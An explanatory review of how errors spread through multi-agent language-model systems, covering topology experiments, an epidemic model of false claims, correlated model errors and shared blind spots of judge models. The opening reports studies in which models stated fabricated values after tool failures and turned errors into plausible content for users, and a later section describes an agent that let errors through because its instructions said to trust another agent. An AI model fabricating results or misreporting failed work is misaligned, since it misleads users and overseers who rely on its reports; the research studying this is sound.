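A cut-off message isn't always so harmful. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values that its tools then failed to return. In their main setup, the model never gave a dishonest answer when the tool's response had the status "error". When the response had the status "ok" but the value had been replaced with "[REDACTED]", 45.3% of answers were dishonest, counting those that repeated the placeholder as if it were the value. When the response broke off before the value, only 3.5% of answers were dishonest.

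The two results are consistent if detection depends on whether the message looks incomplete. Half a table looks like a complete, shorter table, whereas a record that stops before the requested number obviously lacks it. Placeholders helped Fu and colleagues' models, which were looking for gaps, but a placeholder where an answer should be can look like an answer and be reported as one.

There is some evidence that this happens outside experiments. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in an agent system in regular use. Wu considers the most dangerous kind to be when a model turned an error into fluent, plausible content and delivered it to the user.

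### A second path for the same evidence

How the agents were connected made a large difference in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. With faults present, agents in the layout they call Flat completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for Sequential and 3.2% for Hierarchical.

Sequential is the chain of planner, worker, verifier and decision agent. In Hierarchical, a supervisor gives the worker its task, checks the evidence the worker returns, and makes the decision. Flat keeps the Sequential chain and adds a direct link from the worker to the decision agent. This link carries the original evidence, while the verifier receives a copy that the interceptor has damaged.

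In one task, the agents had to identify two book titles. When the request to the worker went missing, the worker never looked for the titles, so it had nothing to send over the direct link. When the evidence handoff went missing, the worker had already found the titles, and the decision agent received them over the direct link.

The totals follow the same pattern. When the evidence handoff never arrived, Flat's success rate was 66.5 percentage points higher than Sequential's and 66.6 points higher than Hierarchical's. When the evidence was altered, Flat's advantage was 41 to 42 points. For faults in requests and observations, the layouts differed by less than one point.

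The shop administration tasks show that a direct link is only one way to recover lost information. These are the success rates with DeepSeek V4 Flash when a message never arrived, for tasks that succeeded without a fault:

| Layout | Request lost | Observation lost | Evidence handoff lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0% |
| Hierarchical | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Flat | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

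In these tasks the worker moves through web pages in a loop, so it often gets another chance to see what it missed. Zhou and colleagues examined 110 runs with a lost observation in the Sequential and Hierarchical layouts. Table data arrived in a later message in 82 of them, and 74 of those succeeded. All 28 runs without this later data failed. The loop ends before the evidence handoff, and none of the 110 matching runs with a lost handoff used a tool again. In the forum, software and office tasks, the agents had no second chance to see lost information at any stage, and no run in any layout succeeded after a request or observation was lost.

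The direct link barely reduced silent failures, which occurred in 17.6% of Sequential runs and 16.6% of Flat runs. They made up 51.6% of all failures under Flat, compared with 18.6% under Sequential, because Flat had far fewer failures of other kinds. Incomplete evidence still caused every software and office task to fail under Flat, even though the direct link had carried a complete copy. One likely reason is that an agent has to use the direct copy when it receives nothing from the verifier, but has no reason to when it receives an approved and plausible version. The requirement for complete evidence may also explain part of this result.

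### What this means for flat organisation

The experiment gives much clearer evidence that a second path helps than that a flat organisation does. Its "flat" structure was a chain with one bypass, though the term often describes a group of equals who all communicate with each other. The hierarchy had no bypass, and a supervisor that received the worker's evidence by two routes might have done as well.

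Flat's lead also reflects the choice of faults, and would have been smaller if they had been spread evenly over the workflow. Five of the six hit the evidence handoff, the only place where the bypass could help, and the main experiment never damaged the bypass itself. In a smaller test where the fault reached both paths, Flat failed in all 18 runs.

An earlier study, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), ranked the layouts differently. It gave groups built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o a member that made errors. Hierarchical groups lost the least performance (5.51), followed by flat groups (10.54) and linear groups (23.72). In these hierarchies, the top agent saw several versions of an answer from agents that had worked on the same subtask. Zhou and colleagues' hierarchy lacked that redundancy, so despite the different rankings, both studies point to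 redundancy as the likely reason some groups withstand errors better.

A shared message pool can serve the same purpose as a bypass. When Jia and colleagues removed essential information from a message, MetaGPT still completed more than 90% of the tasks it could normally do, because later agents could look the information up in the pool. The figure was about 67% for Camel, in which two agents only exchange messages with each other. The two systems did different tasks, so the pool may not explain the whole difference. Extra paths can also carry a false claim to more agents, an effect that neither comparison measured.

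### Changing the model instead

Zhou and colleagues compared changing the layout with changing the model on 1,408 matched cases. Changing the model turned 0.2% to 4.5% of failures into successes. Changing the layout to Flat fixed 19.3% to 27.0%, mostly in different cases.

The choice of model made more difference when the layout left evidence available after a fault. In the Sequential and Hierarchical layouts, about 97% of the tasks that normally succeeded failed under a fault, whichever model ran them, because even a better model can't use evidence it never receives. In the Flat layout, where the evidence was often still available, 36.8% to 61.6% of these tasks failed, depending on the model.

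All three models were fairly small or inexpensive, and a stronger one might have rejected more incomplete messages. Kaynar and colleagues' results suggest that models differ in this respect, but that even good ones have the problem. DeepSeek-V4 stated wrong answers as fact in 5.5% of all runs with a faulty tool, compared with 19% to 26% for the other three agents. In runs with partial data, however, its rate was 27.2%.

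More capable models can also be worse at catching errors if their instructions discourage checking. Jia and colleagues told the judging agent in one system to trust another agent's output unconditionally, then put errors into that output. With DeepSeek-V3, the system still completed 70.6% of the tasks it could normally do, because the judge often ignored the instruction. With GPT-5, which followed the instruction, the system completed only 6.3% of them.

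## How one error spreads through a group of agents, and when it dies out

An agent that receives a false claim doesn't always pass it on. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes when one agent hands its answer to another: the receiver passes on the sender's error, corrects it, or replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

Experiments in 2026 found that errors can either spread through a group of agents or fade. In one, a single false notice reached every agent in five out of six systems. In another, a score for unsupported content fell by more than a third as a text passed through three models. Differences in what evidence the receiving agents had and in how the error got in explain much of the contrast.

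### A model borrowed from epidemics

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model the spread of an error much as epidemiologists model infections. They follow a single false claim, such as the wrong version of a software library. They count an agent as having adopted the claim if it states the claim as fact or bases its work on it, but not if it mentions the claim only to reject it.

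The model needs four quantities:

- sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i has adopted the claim at round t. The average over all agents is the claim's coverage of the group.
- aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads agent j's output, and 0 if it doesn't. Together these ones and zeros form a matrix, A, which describes the topology.
- β (beta) is the probability that an agent with the claim gets one of its readers to adopt it in one round.
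- δ (delta) is the probability that an agent with the claim drops it in one round, for example because it checks a source or forgets.

Take an agent i that has not adopted the claim. One of its sources, agent j, passes the claim to it with probability β·aᵢⱼ·sⱼ(t), because i has to read j, j has to have the claim, and the transmission has to succeed. The probability that j fails to pass it on is therefore 1 − β·aᵢⱼ·sⱼ(t). If the sources act independently, multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that all of them fail. Subtracting that product from 1 gives the chance that at least one succeeds. The full model is:

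sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)·sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))·[1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − β·aᵢⱼ·sⱼ(t))]

The first term is the chance that agent i already had the claim and kept it, and the second is the chance that the agent didn't have the claim and picked it up in this round.

At the start, when hardly any agent has the claim, the formula becomes simpler. The factor 1 − sᵢ(t) is close to 1, and two sources rarely succeed in the same round, so their chances simply add up. If s(t) is the list of all the agents' probabilities and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged, then:

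s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)·I + β·A]·s(t)

Every round multiplies the list by the same matrix. In the long run this makes the list grow by a factor of 1 − δ + β·ρ(A) per round. Here ρ(A), the spectral radius of A, is the factor by which repeated multiplication by A eventually scales a list. In a mesh of n agents it is n − 1, because each agent adds up what it gets from n − 1 others. The claim spreads if the growth factor is above 1, which means:

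β·ρ(A) > δ

In words, an error grows if agents pick it up from each other faster than they drop it.

### Four agents and one wrong answer

Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025 for a mesh. Suppose four agents form a mesh and one starts with a wrong answer. Each agent reads the other three, so ρ(A) is 3 and the early growth factor is 1 − 0.025 + 0.37 × 3 = 2.085.

After one round, the agent that was wrong still has the wrong answer with a probability of 97.5%. Each of the other three has adopted it with a probability of 37%. The average is (0.975 + 3 × 0.37) / 4 = 0.52, up from 0.25. Applying the full formula twice more gives:

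| Round | Agent that started wrong | Each of the others | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| 1 | 97.5% | 37% | 52% |
| 2 | 96% | 69% | 76% |
| 3 | 96% | 87% | 89% |

The growth slows because fewer agents are left to persuade. The early growth factor applies only at the start, since using it for a second round would put the average share of agents holding the error at an impossible 109%. The average levels off at about 97%, with agents occasionally dropping the error and picking it up again.

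The values of β and δ need some caution. Xie and colleagues estimated them from groups of five agents that passed on a random codeword over five rounds, with 20 trials for each topology. Agents have no reason to reject a random codeword because it can't contradict anything they know. The values therefore show how readily agents repeat what they read rather than how readily they believe something false. The researchers also fitted the model to logs of deliberately inserted false claims and got β values of 0.36 and 0.27 for two mesh systems, but the model matched those logs much less closely.

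With a δ this small, almost any mesh satisfies the growth condition. In the four-agent example, a β of just over 0.8% would be enough. Meeting the condition then shows little beyond the fact that agents rarely drop a claim while they keep reading each other.

The model also leaves out some things that matter in practice. In it, an agent that finds out the truth can stop repeating the error but can't persuade others. Two agents that repeat the same source count as two independent chances for a reader to adopt the claim. An agent that reads three others is as open to each as it would be to a single source. If agents divided their attention among their sources instead, ρ(A) would be 1 and the early growth factor would be 1.35. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) notes that epidemic models that divide contacts this way have a different threshold.

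### Why the growth condition fails on a chain

In a one-way chain, each agent reads only the one before it. Each multiplication by A moves the claim one agent along. No agent reads the last one, so repeated multiplication eventually gives zero, which means ρ(A) is 0. The growth condition becomes 0 > δ, which is never true, however high β is.

An error can still reach the end of a chain. In Xie and colleagues' chain of five agents, the estimated β was 0.92, and the codeword reached 92% coverage by the end. Those agents ran for five rounds, so each had several chances to pick it up. Many real chains run only once. With the same β, an error in such a chain has a probability of 0.92⁵, or about 0.66, of surviving five handoffs. If people use only the last agent's output, the error can affect them without multiplying along the way.

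The growth condition can also hold when an error doesn't spread far. Xie and colleagues tested a layer, described in a later section, that checks claims as they pass between agents. In a four-agent star, it cut the estimated β from 0.42 to 0.07. The condition still held because the estimate for δ was zero, but only 18% of the agents had the false claim at the end, compared with 80% without the layer. At a growth rate of about 12% per round, the claim didn't have time to spread far.

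Both mistakes occur because the condition describes what would eventually happen to an error that keeps circulating. It doesn't account for how many rounds there are, where the error starts or which agent's output people use. Xie and colleagues call it a heuristic for early analysis and don't offer it as a calibrated prediction.

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, avoid the problem by following the workflow as it actually runs. They treat every call to an agent as a separate step, so a loop that runs three times becomes a longer path with no loop in it. They run the same task with and without an error and measure how much each agent's input and output change. This gives a strength for each connection, and those strengths form a matrix W. If the longest path has L connections, the total effect depends on the sum:

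I + W + W² + … + Wᴸ

The kth power of W covers paths of length k. In a one-way chain, the sum of these powers includes the path from the first agent to the last, even though the spectral radius is zero. The sum also allows for differences between agents. If four handoffs each pass on 92% of an error and a more careful agent at the fifth passes on half, 36% gets through, compared with 66% if all five pass on 92%.

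Yu and colleagues tested the method on six kinds of workflow with three Qwen models. Its ranking of how strongly errors would affect the final output had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. A statistical model that left out the individual agents reached 0.47. Both rankings are based on how much an injected error changes the final output, so a high rank doesn't necessarily mean that the task will fail.

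### One false notice in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues also tested a meaningful claim. They set up three or four agents in each of six common frameworks for building multi-agent systems. They gave the first agent standing instructions that included a plausible but outdated notice about a data source that had moved.

In five frameworks, every agent had adopted the claim by the end. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2% had. The claim moved one agent at a time in the chains, spread to all the workers once it reached the hub in the stars, and reached everyone within three steps in the meshes. The groups included reviewers, but they didn't reliably stop it.

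Counting only agents that rely on the claim was a sensible precaution. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes an experiment in which an automatic judge counted a teammate's error against the agent that reported it. This makes an error seem to spread when agents are catching it.

The starting point of the error made a large difference in the two star frameworks:

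| Framework | Agents affected when the hub has the error | When a worker has it |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |

If these rates cover all four agents, one affected worker is enough to produce a rate of 25%. In many runs, the claim apparently didn't appear even in that worker's own output.

The connections alone don't explain such a large gap. In the model, an error at the hub of a four-agent star has only about 1.7 times the early effect of one at a worker, because messages are equally persuasive in both directions. In the real systems, the hub tells the workers what to do and they only report back to it, and this difference in authority probably explains part of the gap.

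Xie and colleagues also studied late corrections in a workflow where agents build on each other's documents. When the correction came at step 2, the agents had already produced an average of 1.0 rounds of output that relied on the error. The average rose to 2.9 rounds for a correction at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. A late correction has more to undo, because the design, code and tests may all rely on the same false claim and agree with each other. But this measure counts only the output before the correction, which is bound to grow with time, so it can't show whether agents are less willing to accept a late correction.

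### Texts that improved along a chain

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found in *Hallucination Cascade* that errors mostly shrank. They had chains of two or three models write about ten subjects, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each model received the original question and all earlier answers, then wrote its own version. The researchers split each answer into single claims and gave it a hallucination score from 0 (the claims have full support) to 1 (they have none). The score combines a comparison with verified facts and a judge model's verdict.

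In 250 chains of three models, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272. Factual accuracy fell too, from 0.789 to 0.769. Both can fall together because a cautious editor removes correct details along with doubtful ones. Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims from one agent to the next to see what became of them:

| What the next agent did | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Corrected the claim | 35.2% |
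| Kept an unsupported claim | 21.3% |
| Weakened an unsupported claim | 19.4% |
| Deleted the claim | 11.4% |
| Made an unsupported claim worse | 7.3% |
| Distorted or removed a correct claim | 3.8% |
| Changed its meaning in another way | 1.6% |

In the main experiment, GPT-5.3 always wrote first and LLaMA-3-70B always wrote last, so the improvement might only mean that LLaMA makes fewer unsupported claims. A smaller comparison varied the order. GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it wrote first, and this improved to 0.326 and 0.338 in chains where it wrote last and had two earlier drafts to work from. Chains that ended with LLaMA did better still, at 0.263 and 0.271. Roughly half of the improvement therefore seems to come from the chain, and the rest from the choice of the last model.

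A single model that could look up documents had a hallucination score of 0.352, worse than the chain's. But its accuracy was 0.815, compared with 0.792 for a single model without documents and 0.769 for the chain. Relative to the single model without documents, looking up documents improved both measures, while the chain's rewriting improved the hallucination score but lowered accuracy.

### A slanted judgement that faded

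A bias can also fade along a chain. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, from October 2026, three agents judged in turn whether a Taiwanese official should lose office in a recall vote. The study covered 32 officials and used GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every agent had the same encyclopedia pages and official Facebook posts, but only the first also saw ten real social media comments, most of them in favour of the recall.

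The comments moved the first agent's judgement by 0.171 on a scale from −1 (against) to +1 (in favour). The shift was 0.105 at the second agent and 0.078 at the third, so 54% of it was gone after two handoffs. The shift shrank by 39% at the first handoff but only 26% at the second. A longer chain might remove the rest, but this experiment can't show that it would. When all three agents saw the comments, the later agents' shift was 0.032 larger.

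The written reasons carried most of the remaining influence. Later agents who saw the full message ended up 0.097 away from the judgement they would have reached on the evidence alone. The difference was 0.067 when they saw only the reason, and 0.021 when they saw only the numerical position and confidence. Only 4.9% of the first agents' reasons repeated a specific claim from the comments, so a check for false statements would have found very little. The other reasons still conveyed some of the slant through their more negative tone.

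The agents made larger corrections when the position they received was further from their own reading of the evidence. They moved back by 0.128 on average when the difference was one step, and by 0.222 when it was three steps or more. The simple epidemic model does not capture this effect, because its δ is the same however badly a claim fits the evidence.

These were political judgements with no agreed right answer, so the study measured how an outside influence fades, not how a factual error does. It also didn't compare the chain's accuracy or cost with a single agent's.

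### What an error amplification of 17 means

Comparing topologies directly might seem the best way to find out which of them spread errors. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, topology and task, with models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for a star. The success rates show a much smaller difference. The last column here is calculated from those rates:

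| Arrangement | Reported error amplification | Tasks solved | Failure rate relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Mesh | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Star with links between workers | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Star | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

The amplification figures, estimated from the agents' logs, measure how much extra work coordination failures cause. They don't count wrong answers or agents with a false belief. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failure rates at about 1.1 to 1.3, slightly above what their average success rates imply. In their statistical analysis, error amplification didn't significantly predict success once they controlled for other features of the systems.

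The highest figure can't measure spread, because the independent agents never read each other's work. It reflects a different weakness, the lack of correction, since a final step joins the agents' outputs without comparing them and leaves every agent's mistakes in.

Kim and colleagues found that groups whose agents checked each other's work, or had a hub check it, made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent. Groups of independent agents made 4.6% more. But removing errors didn't guarantee better results. In a planning game where each step depended on the one before, every multi-agent arrangement did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. Kim and colleagues attribute this to agents spending a fixed budget on messages instead of on the problem.

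### Evidence of one's own

In both studies where errors or biases shrank along a chain, the agents had something to compare the message with. Jamshidi and colleagues' models wrote about well-known subjects and could use what they had learned in training. The agents in the recall study all had the official evidence. But general knowledge is little help in judging a notice that a particular data source has moved.

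But an agent may not use the evidence it has. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, tested this with a simple handoff. One agent wrote a draft answer, and a second agent received the draft and the evidence it needed to answer for itself. They used five sets of questions and five receiving models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6. They first checked which questions each receiver could answer without the draft.

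In 297 of the 2,667 such cases (11.1%), the receiver got the answer wrong after seeing the draft. The rate reached 32% for the worst combination of model and question set. Gong and colleagues examined 82 of these changes and found that in 77 of them the receiver had copied the sender's wrong answer. When they reversed a draft's conclusion but left its citations in place, the receivers' accuracy moved with the new conclusion.

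Several obvious remedies didn't help. Labelling the draft as unverified tool output made no measurable difference on the question set with enough data to tell. An explicit instruction to put the evidence first didn't reduce the problem, and neither did letting the receiver answer on its own before it saw the draft. Pointing out exactly where the draft had gone wrong worked best, but that requires someone to already know where the error is.

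Agents would do worse if they ignored all messages. Removing the draft when it was wrong raised accuracy by 1.7 to 10.9 percentage points, depending on the questions, but removing it when it was right lowered accuracy by 20.7 to 25.4 points. Messages can therefore help a group of agents overall even if they cause it to lose some correct answers.

The results of the recall study and the draft experiment are compatible. An agent that places an official on a scale can move the score part of the way back to its own reading, but an agent that names a city or writes a database query has to choose one answer. So an influence that would barely move a score can be enough to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

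### Errors in instructions and errors in the work

How an error enters a group also seems to affect how far it spreads. When Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim as an ordinary message with no sign of authority, in most settings it almost never corrupted the final product. The exception was MetaGPT on mathematics problems, where it did so in 46.7% of runs. These tests counted wrong final products, whereas the test with standing instructions counted agents that adopted the claim, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, messages that looked authoritative succeeded far more often than plain ones.

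One likely reason is that an agent treats its standing instructions as a description of what its operators want, and has little reason to test them. It then repeats a claim from them in its own words, and the next agent can't see that the claim was never a finding. The results with faulty judges in the previous section fit this explanation, since GPT-5 let most errors through when its instructions told it to trust another agent. In the recall study, by contrast, each message told the receiver to treat the earlier judgement as a reference and form its own. A similar instruction failed in Gong and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that wording alone doesn't reliably protect against errors.

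Most errors in ordinary use arise without anyone planting them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failed runs back to their first error. Usually, an agent formed a false belief about the state of the task and sent it to another agent, and one of them acted on it. The first visible symptom appeared a median of five recorded steps after the error began. In one collection of runs, the median was five steps for invented facts and 8.5 for misread observations, though the second figure is based on only ten cases.

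In 90% of the failed runs of Magentic-One, one of the systems in the study, the record already contained evidence against the error, but the agents didn't use it. They lacked a step that required them to compare the evidence with the claim. Because the study includes only failures, it can't measure how many errors agents caught in time. Pitre and colleagues found that faulty reasoning was as common in successful debates as in failed ones, which suggests that agents catch many errors in time.

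Errors that agents make while working may also be harder for other agents to recognise than arbitrary planted claims, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The recall study shows a sign of this. When an agent received a position that differed from its own reading of the evidence, it adopted that position 53% of the time if the sender was a different model and 76% of the time if it was the same model.

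## Why agreement between similar models is weak evidence

Agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, even before they exchange any messages, and so do different models with similar training. The more often they fail on the same questions, the weaker their agreement is as evidence.

### What independent votes would be worth

The case for asking several agents goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published a theorem about juries in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets out its assumptions. Voters choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same chance of being right, which is above one half. The votes are independent, so learning that one voter is wrong doesn't change the odds that another is. Under these assumptions, the probability that a group reaches the right verdict rises with its size (counting only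 odd-numbered groups, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

Suppose five independent agents are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right when three, four or all five of them are, which has a probability of:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

If five agents are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote raises accuracy to about 84%. With fifteen such agents, it would reach 95%. Voting lowers accuracy when the agents are usually wrong. If each of the five were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right 32% of the time.

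Independence is the hardest assumption to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that common causes make votes alike even when the voters never influence each other. Jurors who hear the same lying witness tend to make the same mistake, even if they vote in secret. Language models have common causes even when the agents are kept apart, including overlapping training data, similar training methods, and the prompt and documents that a system gives to all its agents.

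### How correlation reduces the number of votes

The correlation between two agents' errors, r, measures how strongly they tend to fail on the same questions. It is 0 if knowing whether one agent is wrong doesn't help predict whether the other is, and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same questions.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the effect on the share of agents that are right. If n agents are each right with probability p, and r is the average correlation over all pairs, the variance of that share is:

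p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)r)

For independent agents, r is 0 and only p(1 − p)/n remains. The effective number of independent votes is the number of independent agents that would have the same variance:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five agents with r = 0.6 count as 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5 independent votes. Adding more agents soon adds little, because the total can never exceed 1/r, which is about 1.67 when r = 0.6.

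This formula describes the variance of an average and doesn't by itself give the accuracy of a majority vote. As *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) notes, correlations between pairs don't determine the majority's accuracy even for three voters. Two invented groups of five show how much can depend on the rest. In both groups, each agent is right 70% of the time and r is 0.6:

- **Copies.** On 60% of questions, all five agents give one common answer, which is right 70% of the time. On the rest they answer independently. The majority is right 75.5% of the time, somewhat more often than a single agent.
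- **Traps.** On seven questions in twelve, every agent is right. The other five contain a trap, and each agent independently has only a 28% chance of avoiding it. The majority is right 64% of the time, less often than a single agent.

The trap group does worse because its agents are usually wrong on the trap questions, so voting makes a frequent error nearly certain. Adding more agents would make the error even more likely. A measured correlation therefore shows that a group has fewer independent votes than members, but finding out whether voting helps requires testing the vote.

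### How often models make the same mistake

The largest study of shared errors is by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. (Its lead author is not the Kim of the scaling study in the previous section.) It used the stored answers of models on two public leaderboards and asked how often two models that were both wrong had chosen the same wrong option:

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected from random choice |
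|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33.3% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

The often-quoted figure of 60% comes from the smaller collection. Most Hugging Face questions have ten options, so chance agreement is lower there, and its models agreed more relative to chance. Neither percentage can be used as r in the formula above, because r measures whether models fail on the same questions, while these percentages measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong.

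Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face, the only leaderboard with reliable data on this. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy. On Hugging Face, the increase was 5 points.

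Better models may therefore be converging on the same errors. But Kim, Garg and colleagues also note that some wrong options are closer to the truth than others, so better models may rule out the implausible ones and choose the same plausible one. Under either explanation, voting is less reliable. Some pairs of models also made similar errors for no known reason. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had published any connection between the two.

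Newer models show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of questions the vote was wrong even though some model had the right answer.

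*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the effective-votes formula to a panel of nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the models judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between models was 0.391, so the nine models were worth only 2.18 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% for a simulated panel with the same error rates but independent votes.

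The panel was unanimous on 319 sentence pairs and wrong on 9.1% of them. If the judges had erred independently, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Unanimity was still some evidence that an answer was correct, since accuracy fell to 63.1% when at least one judge disagreed. Some of the errors are debatable because people also disagree about many of the pairs, but that explains only part of the result. On pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the nine judges still counted as only 2.67 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation to 0.456.

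Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested newer models than Kohli's, which are now more than a year old, and found similar correlations. Among fifteen models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average correlation was 0.46 on a mix of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one. Chen also found a correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from one model, compared with 0.42 between answers from different models of similar accuracy. By the formula, five copies of the same model are worth 1.2 independent votes, and five different models are worth 1.9.

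Multiple-choice tests may hide questions that every model gets wrong. On one set of 79 science questions, Chen found no such questions when the models chose from a list, but 10 when they had to write their own answers. In a large group, some model will usually pick the right answer from a short list, if only by luck, but agents at work rarely have such a list.

### Several reports, one source

Even very different models will agree if they all rely on the same evidence. Suppose three agents report that a museum is open on a bank holiday. Each cites a different website, but all three sites copied the same outdated press release. This is false corroboration, in which several reports seem to confirm each other but depend on a single source.

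How confident one should be depends heavily on whether the reports are independent. If a source is four times as likely to report "open" when the museum is open as when it is closed, one report turns even odds into 4 to 1, or 80%. Three independent reports would raise the odds to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or 98.5%, but three copies of one report leave them at 4 to 1.

Adding agents can correct for misreadings of the evidence but not for faults in it. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved that as such a jury grows, its chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading. Suppose the evidence points to the right answer in 90% of cases, and each agent independently reads it correctly 80% of the time. A single agent is then right 74% of the time and a majority of five about 85%, but adding more agents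 can't raise accuracy above 90%.

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) describes how an orchestrator, the program or agent that hands out the work, may send one document to several agents and later treat their reports as separate findings. One agent may summarise the document, another translate it and a third criticise it, so the reports look unrelated. Conversely, independent sources can produce nearly identical reports when they describe the same fact, so wording alone doesn't show whether reports are independent.

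Experiments suggest that agents are poor at discounting copies. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), groups of agents that read a common feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, both under majority voting and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) examined which claims enter a memory shared by several agents. The form of a claim's second source affected admission more than whether the claim was true, even if that source was a perfect copy of the first.

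Checking who published each source may not be enough either. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (2026) looked for facts that several authorities confirm independently, using official sanctions lists as one test. Some lists republish others, and authorities with separate websites may draw on the same data, so counting publishers overstates the number of independent confirmations. Only a minority of the study's decisions had the corroboration its method required.

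### When a judge shares the blind spot

Many systems use one model to check another's work. This is also a kind of vote, and an error gets through when both models accept it.

Kim, Garg and colleagues used a judge model's own answers as the answer key for grading other models. Judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they had made the same mistake. This effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own developer. Judges also underrated more accurate models, because they couldn't give credit for right answers they had missed. These results may overstate the problem, since judges in practice often see an explanation as well as an answer, which gives them more to check.

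Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that assessed the same true and false claims separately. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, the share of false claims that both accept is:

p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose an agent and its judge each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, 4% of false claims would get past both. If their errors have a correlation of r = 0.4, 10.4% get past both. Using a less similar judge, so that r falls to 0.3, reduces this to 8.8%. Halving the judge's error rate while r stays at 0.4 reduces it to 6.8%. A more accurate judge can therefore help more than a less similar one.

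Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked the models about pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. This method exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted in their text answers, depending on the test. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent. Training a model to be consistent may therefore make its remaining errors harder to find.

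A whole generation of models can also share a weakness. Even the best of the 14 models that Fu and colleagues tested often failed to notice missing text. If an agent leaves out a condition and its judge is equally poor at spotting omissions, a second judge of the same kind probably won't help much.

### What mixing models achieves

Building the group from different models is the usual remedy, and it reduces correlation, but often by less than expected. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The three most correlated pairs were all from different developers, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each developer reduced the panel from 2.18 effective votes to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

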